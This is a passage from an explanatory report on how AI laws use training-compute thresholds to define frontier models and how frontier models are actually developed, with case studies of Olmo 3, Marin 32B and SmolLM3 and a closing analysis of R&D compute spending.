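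The three states count the compute used in the original run and in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies. Including this later training used to make almost no difference. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). At that ratio, post-training would add 1% to the example. If the developer spent a hundred times as much compute on reinforcement learning, post-training would match pre-training and the total would cross the American line.

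| Version of the example | Total training compute | EU line (10²⁵) | State line (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 5.40 × 10²⁵ | above | below |
| With post-training at 1% of pre-training | 5.45 × 10²⁵ | above | below |
| With post-training equal to pre-training | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | above | above |

Epoch AI mentions an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, at least for a while. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take eight months. A model could therefore legally become a frontier model through updates, without new pre-training.

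The EU's test refers to the cumulative compute used for training, which, read plainly, includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubted that the phrase captures the source of a reasoning model's capabilities unless it is stretched "quite far". Some of that capability comes from the compute a model uses while it works on an answer, after training has ended.

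It also matters who does the later training. If a start-up downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and fine-tunes it on a few rented chips, the result seems to count as a frontier model in California, because the original run counts toward the total. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has themselves used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the law's threshold. On this reading the start-up has no duties under the law, even if its fine-tuning removed the model's safeguards.

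### Better models with less compute

GPT-5 is the best-known case against using compute as a proxy for capability. It outperformed its predecessor, GPT-4.5, on many useful tasks, including programming, but Epoch AI estimates that it very likely took less compute to train. OpenAI has not published the figures.

Epoch AI's explanation is that the techniques behind reasoning models had made post-training unusually good value. In its illustration with round numbers, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, the same spending on post-training could give equal performance after only $20 million of pre-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have needed more experiments, data and time, and it was under pressure from competitors.

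If a legal compute threshold had fallen between the two models, the law would have covered only the weaker one. Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary because developers would soon have to increase their total compute again to keep improving. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

GPT-5 was one of many such cases. Epoch AI estimates that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, these models took less than 6 × 10²⁵, well below the American line.

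SB 53 was supposed to put the recommendations of Bommasani and colleagues into effect, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), but its definition probably leaves out several of the models they had in mind. Their examples of frontier models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. A dense model of that size would need about 520 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations in pre-training, and Caputo cites an estimate of 300 trillion for the world's entire stock of tokens.

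General efficiency gains have the same effect more gradually. If a model of a given ability needs a third as much compute each year, in line with the fall in development costs described earlier, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The performance clause that California's legislators dropped from SB 1047 would have covered such a model.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, can be faster still. The small model picks up much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. The state laws count the compute used to train the small model and any model it was modified from, but they do not mention the separate model that produced the training data. Epoch AI asks whether that compute should count too. A practical argument against counting it is that the internet is full of AI-written text, so almost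 every new model has learned something from a larger one, and a law would have to set a threshold for how much learning counts. New York's original clause avoided some of this difficulty by covering only deliberate distillation above a minimum cost.

Compute used to run a model doesn't count either. Two companies can get different levels of ability from the same model if one lets it work longer on each problem.

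### Too many models above the line

A growing number of unremarkable models will exceed the line, even as some capable ones stay below it. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) cites a figure from the same research of 357 models above the European line by 2030. The European line is ten times lower but would cover only about 50% more models, because by then most large new models would exceed both lines.

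The projection assumes that the compute used in the largest training run keeps growing by a factor of 4.6 a year. In a pessimistic scenario, spending on the largest computing cluster levels off at $30 billion, and 61 models pass 10²⁶ by 2030. In an optimistic scenario, that spending reaches about $1 trillion, more developers train very large models, and 528 models pass 10²⁶ by 2030.

These are not forecasts of how many models the law will cover, because Epoch AI counted only publicly known models that were notable in some way, such as those that were widely used or had set a record. It also treated DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. SB 53 requires a new report for every substantially modified version of a frontier model, so the number of reports could be considerably higher.

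Even in the pessimistic scenario, a line meant for a handful of models covers dozens. Maldonado calls the result a compliance tax on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. In the American states, the revenue test limits this burden by exempting smaller companies from the most expensive duties. But a large company would still have to apply its risk plan to every model above the line, including those that fell behind the frontier long ago.

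### What else could a law measure?

SB 53 contains a useful standard for comparing the alternatives. It requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple this is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify it.

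Testing capability directly would bring the law closer to its subject. A capability test would have ranked GPT-5 above GPT-4.5, and it can identify a distilled model as easily as any other. Maldonado wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it up to date. Sexton also favours a definition that federal experts can adjust.

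But nobody can test a model before it exists, so a developer would learn whether the law applied only after paying for the training. The result also depends on which tests are used and how hard the testers try, so a company that wanted to stay below the line would have a reason to test less thoroughly. Regulators also have to decide which models to test. The EU's definition rests on capability, but Caputo expected the compute figure to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because the EU's AI Office has limited resources and needs some way to choose.

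A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, would move with the leading models. In Epoch AI's main scenario, only about 11 of the notable models released in 2030 would meet that threshold, so the group would stay small without anyone having to amend the law. The EU already defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model has fallen behind.

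Under a relative rule, a model can drop out of the group without becoming any less dangerous, as with GPT-4. Such a rule also gives companies little advance notice. To know whether its next model will be covered, a company would need to know what its rivals are about to train, and they often keep even their past figures secret.

Rules that apply to companies instead of individual models avoid many of these problems. A company knows whether it is a large AI developer long before it trains a particular model, and outsiders usually know too. A rule that covered all of a large developer's work would have applied to GPT-5 regardless of the size of its final training run. It could also cover the experiments behind a model, which the compute thresholds leave out. OpenAI's spending on such experiments probably grew in 2025, even though the training run for its flagship model shrank. Epoch AI estimates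 that OpenAI's total research and development compute cost about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025.

The American state laws consider a company's revenue only if it trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and revenue is a poor guide to what a company can build. A start-up with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell could train one of the most capable models in the world and have only the lighter duties in California and none under the federal draft. New York's original test, based on spending on compute, would have covered it. The California committee reports that legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns.

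Rules that apply only to large developers can also cover too little. They would miss a small firm that distils a dangerous model or removes the safeguards from an open-weight one. A capability test works better in these cases, provided that someone knows to run it.

Much of the criticism of compute thresholds is weaker if the threshold only decides who has to look for danger. In California, the developer of a model that crosses the line must publish certain facts and, if the company is large, test for dangerous capabilities. Crossing the line doesn't make the model illegal or officially risky, and for a harmless model it means some paperwork. Sexton wants definitions to focus more on capability but still considers compute a workable proxy.

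A compute threshold used as a first filter should be low, however, because a model that falls below it may never be examined further. The EU's threshold suits this purpose better than those of the American states. It is ten times lower, developers can argue for an exemption, and the Commission can add a model that falls below it. The state laws allow neither correction. California's legislators acknowledged this gap in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and might then need a separate law.

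The threshold will also have to change over time, and this is easier in the EU because the Commission can amend it in response to better algorithms or hardware. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers, but legislators removed that power. The state's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, and only the Legislature can act on them. In Illinois, the first official report that may recommend changes is not due until January 2029. If training runs grow as fast as Epoch AI assumed, the largest in January 2029 will be about twenty times the size of the largest in January 2027.

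## How is a frontier model developed, step by step?

Much of the compute counted under these laws goes into the final training run, which comes late in a model's development. Before it, researchers test ideas on small models, repeat the promising tests at larger scale and use the results to plan the final run. Post-training and evaluation come afterwards. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs made up a minority of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

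Different people usually handle different steps. In *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, Raffel (2025) thinks semi-isolated teams develop many frontier models. One team chooses the training method and the architecture, which is how the model's parameters are arranged. Another prepares the pre-training data, engineers keep the chips working together, and a post-training team turns the pre-trained model into something people can use. Raffel doubts that the work divides this neatly. For instance, the best way to filter the pre-training data may depend on which abilities the post-training team wants to bring out.

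Frontier developers publish little about what went wrong during development, so the fullest records come from open projects with smaller models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Marin, an open research project, has published a retrospective on its Marin 32B. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) covers the company's small model SmolLM3. The largest Olmo 3 model and Marin 32B have 32 billion parameters each. By the six-operations rule, each took a little over 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train, 5 or 6% of the figure for GPT-4, and SmolLM3 took about 2 × 10²³. A frontier developer goes through similar steps but may run into problems that never appear in models this small.

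### From a proposal to a small experiment

A developer usually starts from a baseline, a design with settings that have worked before, and looks for changes that improve it. Meta started Llama 3 from Llama 2, and Moonshot based Kimi K2 on the design of DeepSeek-V3. At the outset, the team doesn't know which changes would help, and plausible reasoning often gives the wrong answer.

Hugging Face notes, for example, that training on scientific papers can make small models worse, perhaps because the writing is so specialised, even though papers look like excellent training material. For SmolLM3, the team tried using computer code for a quarter of the training data, because other researchers had found that code improves general reasoning. Scores on English tests fell significantly. With 10% code, the scores were no better than with none, but the team kept the 10% because it wanted a model that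 could program.

To test a proposal, the SmolLM3 team changed one thing and kept everything else the same. Its main test model had 1 billion parameters and trained on 45 billion tokens, which took a day and a half on eight chips. In other tests, the team trained the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 11 trillion planned. A change that helped could become part of the baseline for the next test. This approach can miss combinations, since two changes that each help on their own may not help together.

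It is also hard to tell whether a small model has improved. Many benchmarks are so difficult for it that it does no better than guessing, and noise hides the differences between versions. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues pooled the scores of related tests, dropped some of the noisiest tests and developed substitute measures for small models. One common substitute is the probability a model assigns to the right answer, which can rise long before the model starts choosing that answer.

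Loss, the model's error in predicting text, is less noisy but can mislead when the data changes. A model trained on Wikipedia gets a lower loss than one trained on ordinary web pages, because encyclopedia articles are easier to predict, but it isn't necessarily more capable.

Developers sometimes choose a method that didn't do best in a small test. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* compares schedules for the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. A schedule called cosine did best, while an alternative called WSD was described as one that "isn't terrible". Marin still used a WSD-style schedule for its 32-billion-parameter model. WSD holds the learning rate steady for a long stretch, so the team can decide late in the run how long to train, whereas cosine would have required it to decide at the start.

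### Repeating the test at larger scale

The team repeats the promising tests with more compute, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, or harm it. For pre-training, it can describe the results with a scaling law, a fitted formula for the loss:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−a)

C is the training compute, and L(C) is the average loss on text that the model did not train on. E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, since nobody's writing is fully predictable. A sets the size of the avoidable loss, and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. With ten times the compute, 71% of the avoidable loss remains if a is 0.15, and 79% remains if a is 0.10.

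The team knows the general shape of the curve beforehand, but it has to find E, A and a for its own design and data by training a series of models and choosing the values that best fit their losses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is planning a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. It has a method that works, and a researcher proposes a new one. If x stands for C / 10²¹, the losses are

old method: 1.7 + 1.0 × x^(−0.15)

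new method: 1.7 + 0.9 × x^(−0.10)

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss with old method | Loss with new method |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 3.70 | 3.13 |
| 10²⁰ | 3.11 | 2.83 |
| 10²¹ | 2.70 | 2.60 |
| 10²³ | 2.20 | 2.27 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.95 | 2.06 |

The new method does better than the old one in every test up to 10²¹ FLOP. But the curves cross at about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP (x^0.05 = 1/0.9 gives x ≈ 8.2, where x is compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP). Beyond that the old method is better, and at 10²⁵ FLOP the new one would need about 35 times as much compute to match it. A team that ran only the test at 10²¹ FLOP would have no warning of this. Running all three small tests could have shown it the new method's lead shrinking from 0.57 to 0.28 to 0.10.

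In Hugging Face's experience, a team can confidently rule out a change that hurts at small scale, but a change that helps needs further tests. This rule saves a lot of compute, but it is only reliable if curves like these don't cross. If the developer had started with the new method and tested the old one as a proposal, following the rule would have meant rejecting the old method, which was the better choice.

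Fitting a curve reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. If the new method's exponent were 0.14, the crossing would move to about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the new method would still be narrowly ahead in the planned run. A small error in the exponent can reverse the decision. *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, reports a simulation in which the usual confidence intervals were too narrow for runs larger than those used to fit the curve.

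The choice of test runs also affects the fit. Many researchers give every test model the same number of training tokens per parameter, so model size and data always grow together. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show that this makes their effects hard to separate, and a little noise can change the fitted values a lot.

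Even so, a careful forecast can be very accurate. In 2026, before training a model with 25 billion parameters and 10²³ FLOP, Marin recorded a prediction of its final loss. The prediction used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of the actual loss, according to Marin's model card *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. For a loss near 2, that is an error of about 0.004, far smaller than the gaps in the table. But the forecast was for a single recipe, which included rules for adjusting the learning rate in longer runs. A recipe with new parts needs its own tests, and predicting the loss is easier than predicting what a model will be able to do.

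### Starting the final run

Developers who rely on scaling laws assume that the software works equally well at every size. Hugging Face ran extensive small experiments and a series of checks before it started training SmolLM3 on 384 chips, but training slowed dramatically within hours.

The full dataset took up 24 terabytes, and the shared storage system was almost out of space. The system had begun moving files to slower storage during training, which left the chips waiting for data. The team copied the dataset to every machine's local disks and kept a spare machine with its own copy in case another failed.

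The sudden drops in speed continued. The team could reproduce them on any single machine, which ruled out faulty hardware. The only remaining difference from the earlier tests was the planned number of training steps, about 3 million instead of 32,000. When the team lowered that number, the drops became smaller. The program that fed data to the chips was building an index that grew with the number of steps and used too much memory in a long run. The team replaced that program with the one it had used for SmolLM2, the previous model.

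The replacement read long documents straight through, so one bad file of computer code could fill a whole batch and make the loss jump. The team reshuffled the data and launched again.

Training then went smoothly for two days. But at around 1 trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was doing worse on benchmarks than SmolLM2 had at the same stage, although it was almost twice the size and had better data. Its loss curve looked normal. The team had tested every change to the design and data, so it suspected tensor parallelism, one of the few things it had not checked. Tensor parallelism splits each layer of a model between chips, and SmolLM3 needed it because, unlike SmolLM2, it did not fit on one chip.

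To find out, the team trained a model of SmolLM2's size with the new setup, once split across two chips and once without the split. The split version did worse. The software had given both chips the same seed for generating random numbers, so the two parts of the model started with correlated values when they should have been independent. The fix took a few lines of code. The team found the bug within a day of noticing the gap and started the run over, discarding 1 trillion tokens of training.

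The small experiments on the 3-billion-parameter model had the same bug. They didn't reveal it because they compared new versions of the model with each other, and every version had the bug. The team could see it only because they had kept SmolLM2's intermediate results.

### Repairs during a run

Marin planned its 32-billion-parameter model largely as a bigger version of its 8-billion-parameter one. The team reused most of the data and settings, and expected to make changes along the way. They had begun the smaller model accepting that they didn't fully know the best way to train it. Some changes were due to hardware. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the larger run started on chips that Google could take back at any time. When one of the four groups of chips became unavailable, the team cut the batch size from 8,192 text sequences to 7,680, which could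 be divided evenly among the remaining three groups.

A more serious problem was loss spikes, sudden jumps in the model's error. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on an earlier Olmo model, describes them as common, costly and bad for the finished model. Marin 32B had many more of them than the 8-billion-parameter model. The team's trial of a 70-billion-parameter model, more than twice the size of Marin 32B, had also been stable, so it hadn't revealed the problem.

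At first the model recovered quickly after each spike, and it was reassuringly well ahead of Marin's other models for the compute it had used. From the start, the team had capped the size of the gradients, which the algorithm uses to change the parameters. After about 56,000 steps it lowered the cap to a fifth of its original value, but the spikes continued. Marin observed in its working notes that an unusually large update always came before a spike, so it also limited the size of the updates and later skipped the most extreme ones. This may have made the spikes milder, but by step 80,000 they were unavoidable.

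The team tried to save the run without changing the model's design. It rebuilt the optimizer's record of past updates and restarted, which helped for a few thousand steps. It then switched to another optimizer, Muon, but the loss started climbing after a while. Both failures suggested that the cause was in the model itself.

To stop the spikes, the team added a small change called QK-Norm to the half-trained model, keeping the existing parameters. The attention mechanism, which determines how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, multiplies pairs of vectors. Training can become unstable if these vectors grow too large, so QK-Norm rescales them before they are multiplied. The loss rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared.

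Other developers had already reported that QK-Norm prevents spikes. Marin's team had left it out because its earlier models were stable without it, and later blamed this partly on "hubris". But the team also noted that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without QK-Norm. The team had fixed the problem without fully explaining why this model needed the fix.

The team hit another problem in the last phase, when it lowered the learning rate and added higher-quality data. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. The team found that the test questions were in the training data, which should have raised the score. But the training copies lacked some markup that the standard test included, and the model did much worse when the markup appeared. The team had already changed its software to remove the test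 file, but an old copy remained on the cluster.

The training loss also shifted abruptly near step 190,000, while the loss on separate validation text didn't change. This suggested that the cause was the data rather than the model. Marin had shuffled its data with a simple formula that steps through the dataset at a fixed interval, and some intervals can put related documents close together.

The team went back to step 160,000 and repeated the last phase with a better shuffling method and different math data. The GSM8K score rose from 55% to 69%, and the score on a programming test rose from 29% to 43%. Because the team changed the shuffling and the data together, and added more Python code partway through, it's unclear how much each change contributed. The abandoned attempt had used about 1.07 trillion tokens, a seventh of the total, not counting some short diagnostic runs.

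### Post-training

Olmo 3's developers post-trained their reasoning model in three stages. They first trained it to imitate worked answers, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning.

Training and evaluating this model took about 56 days on up to 1,024 chips, with 47 days for pre-training and related stages and 9 for post-training. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, which covers using their best recipe but not the research that produced it. The first part of pre-training was a single long run. In post-training, they ran each stage several times with different learning rates and other settings because they did not know in advance which would work best.

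Developers often test pre-training ideas on a smaller model, but for small post-training experiments Hugging Face almost always uses the model it intends to release, with less data or a simpler algorithm. Post-training results depend too much on the particular model to test on a different one, so lessons from one model may not carry over to the next.

When to stop was also an open question. After the 56 days, the Olmo team extended the reinforcement learning and got a better model, which it released as Olmo 3.1 Think.

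### Why reinforcement learning has fewer settled rules

In RL, the model produces its own training material by attempting problems, so the material changes as the model improves, unlike the fixed text used in pre-training. In a common method, the model attempts a problem 16 times, and the algorithm subtracts the average score from each attempt's score. If 4 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Problems that were useful at the start can therefore become too easy for the model to learn from.

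Developers have also had less time to study RL at scale. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) called the way developers scaled it up "more art than science". DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours of RL for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, which was less than 4% of its pre-training compute. OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

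Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 chip-hours looking for a scaling law, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and math problems that a computer could check. They fitted an S-shaped curve, which in slightly different symbols is

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^b)

R(C) is the model's success rate on problems held back from training, after RL compute C. It starts at R₀ and approaches a ceiling, R_max. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and b sets how steeply the curve rises.

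The ceiling depends on the method, sometimes on details that look trivial. RL systems usually generate attempts with one program and update the model with another, and small rounding differences cause the two programs to compute different probabilities for the same token. MiniMax, which publishes open-weight models, had traced the worst of these mismatches to the model's last layer and fixed them by using more precise numbers there. When Khatri and colleagues applied this fix to their starting method, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

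Yet in the final recipe, which combined the best choices from many tests, leaving out the fix made little difference to the same model. The fix helped again with a larger model of a different design. The effect of a change can depend on the rest of the recipe, so a developer can't simply look up which changes are worth making.

Curves also cross in RL. When the researchers let the model write longer answers, it improved more slowly at first but eventually did better. Larger batches had the same effect. In both cases, the worse setting would have looked better in a short test.

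With the final recipe, Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and closely predicted the results up to 100,000. This is impressive for RL, but the full run was only twice as long as the part they fitted, whereas Marin's pre-training forecast used 1/300 as much compute as the run it predicted. Results also varied across three repeats of the same recipe, which suggested an error of about 0.02 either way in the curve's ceiling.

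*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a similar limit a year later. Its forecasts were highly reliable up to twice the compute for math, but less so for coding and planning. It compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler formula, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. On average, both fitted the observed results almost perfectly, but their predictions must eventually diverge because the S-shaped curve levels off while the simpler formula keeps rising. Scores usually level off only after more RL than most developers can afford, so a good fit to a short run doesn't show where the ceiling is or whether the run is near it.

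An accurate forecast of a model's performance on held-back problems may still be little help in predicting its performance on other tasks. When Khatri and colleagues trained with small batches, their model stopped improving on other benchmarks while it was still getting better at problems like those it had trained on.

### Evaluation before release

Developers evaluate a model throughout its development, and the last round helps them decide whether it is finished. They know which tests they'll use and how rival models score, but they still have to work out whether a good score reflects real ability. Hugging Face advises choosing the tests before starting post-training, but it was in a hurry with SmolLM3 and began training before many of the tests were ready. The test for handling long documents was ready only a few days before release.

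Some important tests are small. The 2025 edition of AIME, a math competition, has 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points. Hugging Face had the model attempt each problem 64 times and averaged the results to reduce the effect of luck, but the score still depends on only 30 problems. For coding, Hugging Face used one version of a benchmark during development and a newer version for the final release, which gives some protection against choosing settings that happen to suit a particular test.

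Scores can also miss a fault completely. While chatting with unfinished versions of SmolLM3, the team discovered that their data-processing code had deleted from the training data every system message, the standing instructions that tell an assistant how to behave.

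## Is building AI exploration, or a recipe at larger scale?

The teams behind Marin 32B and SmolLM3 ran into repeated surprises. This could mean that building large models is exploration, in which nobody knows beforehand what will work. Or these small teams may have been learning what bigger companies already knew. In that case, a company with a good recipe and enough chips could count on getting a better model.

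### The case for a recipe

The best-known argument for the recipe view is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, found the same pattern repeated across seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps for a while and then stops helping. Eventually a more general method outperforms the program by using far more computation.

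The computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give computers a human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, except that the programs also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. Neural networks then did better still, with even less built-in knowledge and more computation.

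Language models have fit the pattern since Sutton wrote about it. Most developers still pre-train some form of the transformer, a 2017 design built around the attention mechanism. When the method stays fixed, the results can be very predictable, as Marin showed by forecasting a training run's final loss.

In Sequoia Capital's 2025 interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, who used to lead research at OpenAI, names three ideas he thinks will be enough for AGI: language models built on transformers, scaling up their pre-training, and reasoning. He expects that people looking back from 2035 will see no new fundamental ideas after these. He recalls that when OpenAI had just trained GPT-3 in 2020, the next steps were already fairly obvious inside the company. It would scale up pre-training, add images and other kinds of input until a model could operate a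 computer, and experiment with letting models use more computation on each answer. OpenAI and its rivals went on to do all of this.

But both arguments concern broad ideas, and a developer needs much more than that to train a model. Sutton recommends search and learning because they can use almost any amount of computation, but many algorithms search or learn. Even in his account of speech recognition, cheap computing helped only once someone had found a way to use it well.

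McGrew calls developing and refining the three ideas "extremely hard". OpenAI started serious work on reasoning in 2021 and released its first reasoning model in September 2024. The researchers had wanted that model to use tools while it reasoned, which McGrew considers a fairly obvious step, but they needed about six more months to get this working and release it. A list of successful ideas also leaves out a lot of other work. For example, OpenAI spent years teaching a robot to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. Some of that work later helped with language models, but robotics is not one of McGrew's three ideas.

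### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher, said while accepting an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that the field had "become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He and his co-author Benjamin Recht explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that they meant a way of working that gets practical results, and did not intend the word as an insult. They admired many of those results but objected to researchers "trying things until they work", and asked for controlled experiments, like those in physics, that would show why a method worked.

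One of their examples concerns the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters. Practitioners change a model's design until the usual algorithm can fit it to the data. If they then switch to an algorithm that reduces the training error faster, the model may do worse on new data, because they picked a design that suited the old algorithm. Khatri and colleagues had a similar problem in reinforcement learning eight years later, when a fix that clearly helped their starting recipe made little difference to their final one.

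Another of Rahimi and Recht's examples turned out to be weaker than they had thought. In it, a small change in how the software rounded numbers made training fail. A colleague found that the change had rounded one setting from 0.999 to 1, which caused divisions by zero. Rahimi and Recht conceded that the failure came from a software bug and was not evidence about the algorithm itself.

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, called the charge insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He pointed out that inventions have nearly always come before the theory that explains them. Steam engines came before thermodynamics, and telescopes came before the theory of optics. He also thought the criticism was dangerous. Researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because they could not prove that training would succeed, even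 though the networks often worked well.

Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, replied that the problem was teaching rather than theory. He suggested that LeCun was probably so good at building models because he had run more experiments than almost anyone, but that this skill looked like magic to a newcomer. The complaint persisted, and Quartz's *Google’s engineers say that “magic spells” are ruining AI research* describes later proposals for addressing it, such as deleting parts of an algorithm to see what breaks.

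LeCun and Rahimi disagreed about how much was wrong with the field, but neither claimed that researchers could use theory to predict which methods would succeed. This gives the exploration view some support but isn't decisive, because people can follow a recipe without understanding it, as bakers did long before anyone knew what yeast was. The more important test is whether the same steps still give the expected result when the developer changes the scale or adds something new, and Marin's design failed that test at 32 billion parameters.

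### What developers spend on final runs

If developers had a reliable recipe, they would presumably use most of their research and development (R&D) compute to follow it. Denain and Wu compared three companies' total R&D compute spending with the estimated cost of their final training runs, including post-training. The last column of the table can be calculated from the others.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Release dates of models counted | Share spent on final runs | Everything else |
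|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion (2024) | April 2024 to March 2025 | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | $141 million (October 2024 to September 2025) | January to December 2025 | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million (July 2024 to June 2025) | October 2024 to September 2025 | 12.3% | $189 million |

The release dates run one quarter behind the spending because a company pays for a model's development months before releasing it. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Z.ai's figure excludes hardware the company owned, so the true share spent on its final runs may be lower.

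To estimate the cost of a final run, Denain and Wu usually start from the number of operations it took:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. For the Chinese companies, the study assumes Nvidia's H800 chip, with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the usual number format.

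At 25% utilisation, each chip does about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour, so a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 3.4 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $6.7 million.

The companies rarely publish their utilisation or prices, and the estimated cost depends heavily on both. The same run would cost $3.6 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour, but $16.9 million at 15% and $3. Denain and Wu therefore repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. Each time, they used the same price and utilisation for every model, since both depend largely on market conditions. If they had drawn separate values for each model, some of the errors would have cancelled out and the totals would have looked more certain than they are.

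Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, because the model spends much of the time generating attempts. The study's main text assumes 5 to 20% utilisation for this stage, but its appendix gives 1 to 10%. The lower range would at least double the estimated cost of reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's total is less certain than the other two. It comes from documents that investors received in September 2024 and journalists later saw, so the figures for the last months of the year were projections. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. If the period was three years, the total rises to $6 billion and the share for final runs falls to 8%.

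Most of OpenAI's 9.6% comes from one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that its final run used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of these ranges gives a cost of about $390 million. The top of all three gives $1.2 billion, which is still only 24% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. The 9.6% figure could easily be wrong, but final runs almost certainly accounted for a minority of that spending.

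### How much of the rest is exploration?

Denain and Wu describe the final run as the last step in "a long, expensive process of exploration", but the money not spent on that run also paid for synthetic training data and for models that were never released. Once developers have a working method for generating data with models, producing another trillion tokens is closer to manufacturing than to research. An unreleased model might be a failed experiment or a finished product that the company decided not to sell.

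The last column of the table is therefore an upper bound on what the companies spent on exploration outside their final runs. It is a fairly robust one. Routine work would have to make up 89% of OpenAI's remaining spending before exploration cost the company less than its final runs did. At MiniMax, 71% would be enough. (Some exploration also happens within final runs, as when Marin tried one remedy after another for its loss spikes.)

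Experiments also differ in how exploratory they are. If each one cost 1% as much as OpenAI's final runs, the rest of the budget would pay for about 940 of them. Some might test a new way to train a model to reason, while others might only find the best learning rate for a method the company already trusted. A defender of the recipe view could accept that experiments cost more than final runs but argue that most of them only refined a recipe, and the spending figures can't rule this out.

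The study also measures dollars rather than operations. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs, because jobs fail and machines stand idle while researchers fix bugs. If final runs used the chips twice as efficiently as experiments do, they would account for about 18% of operations at OpenAI and 37% at MiniMax. They would have to be 3.4 times as efficient to account for half at MiniMax.

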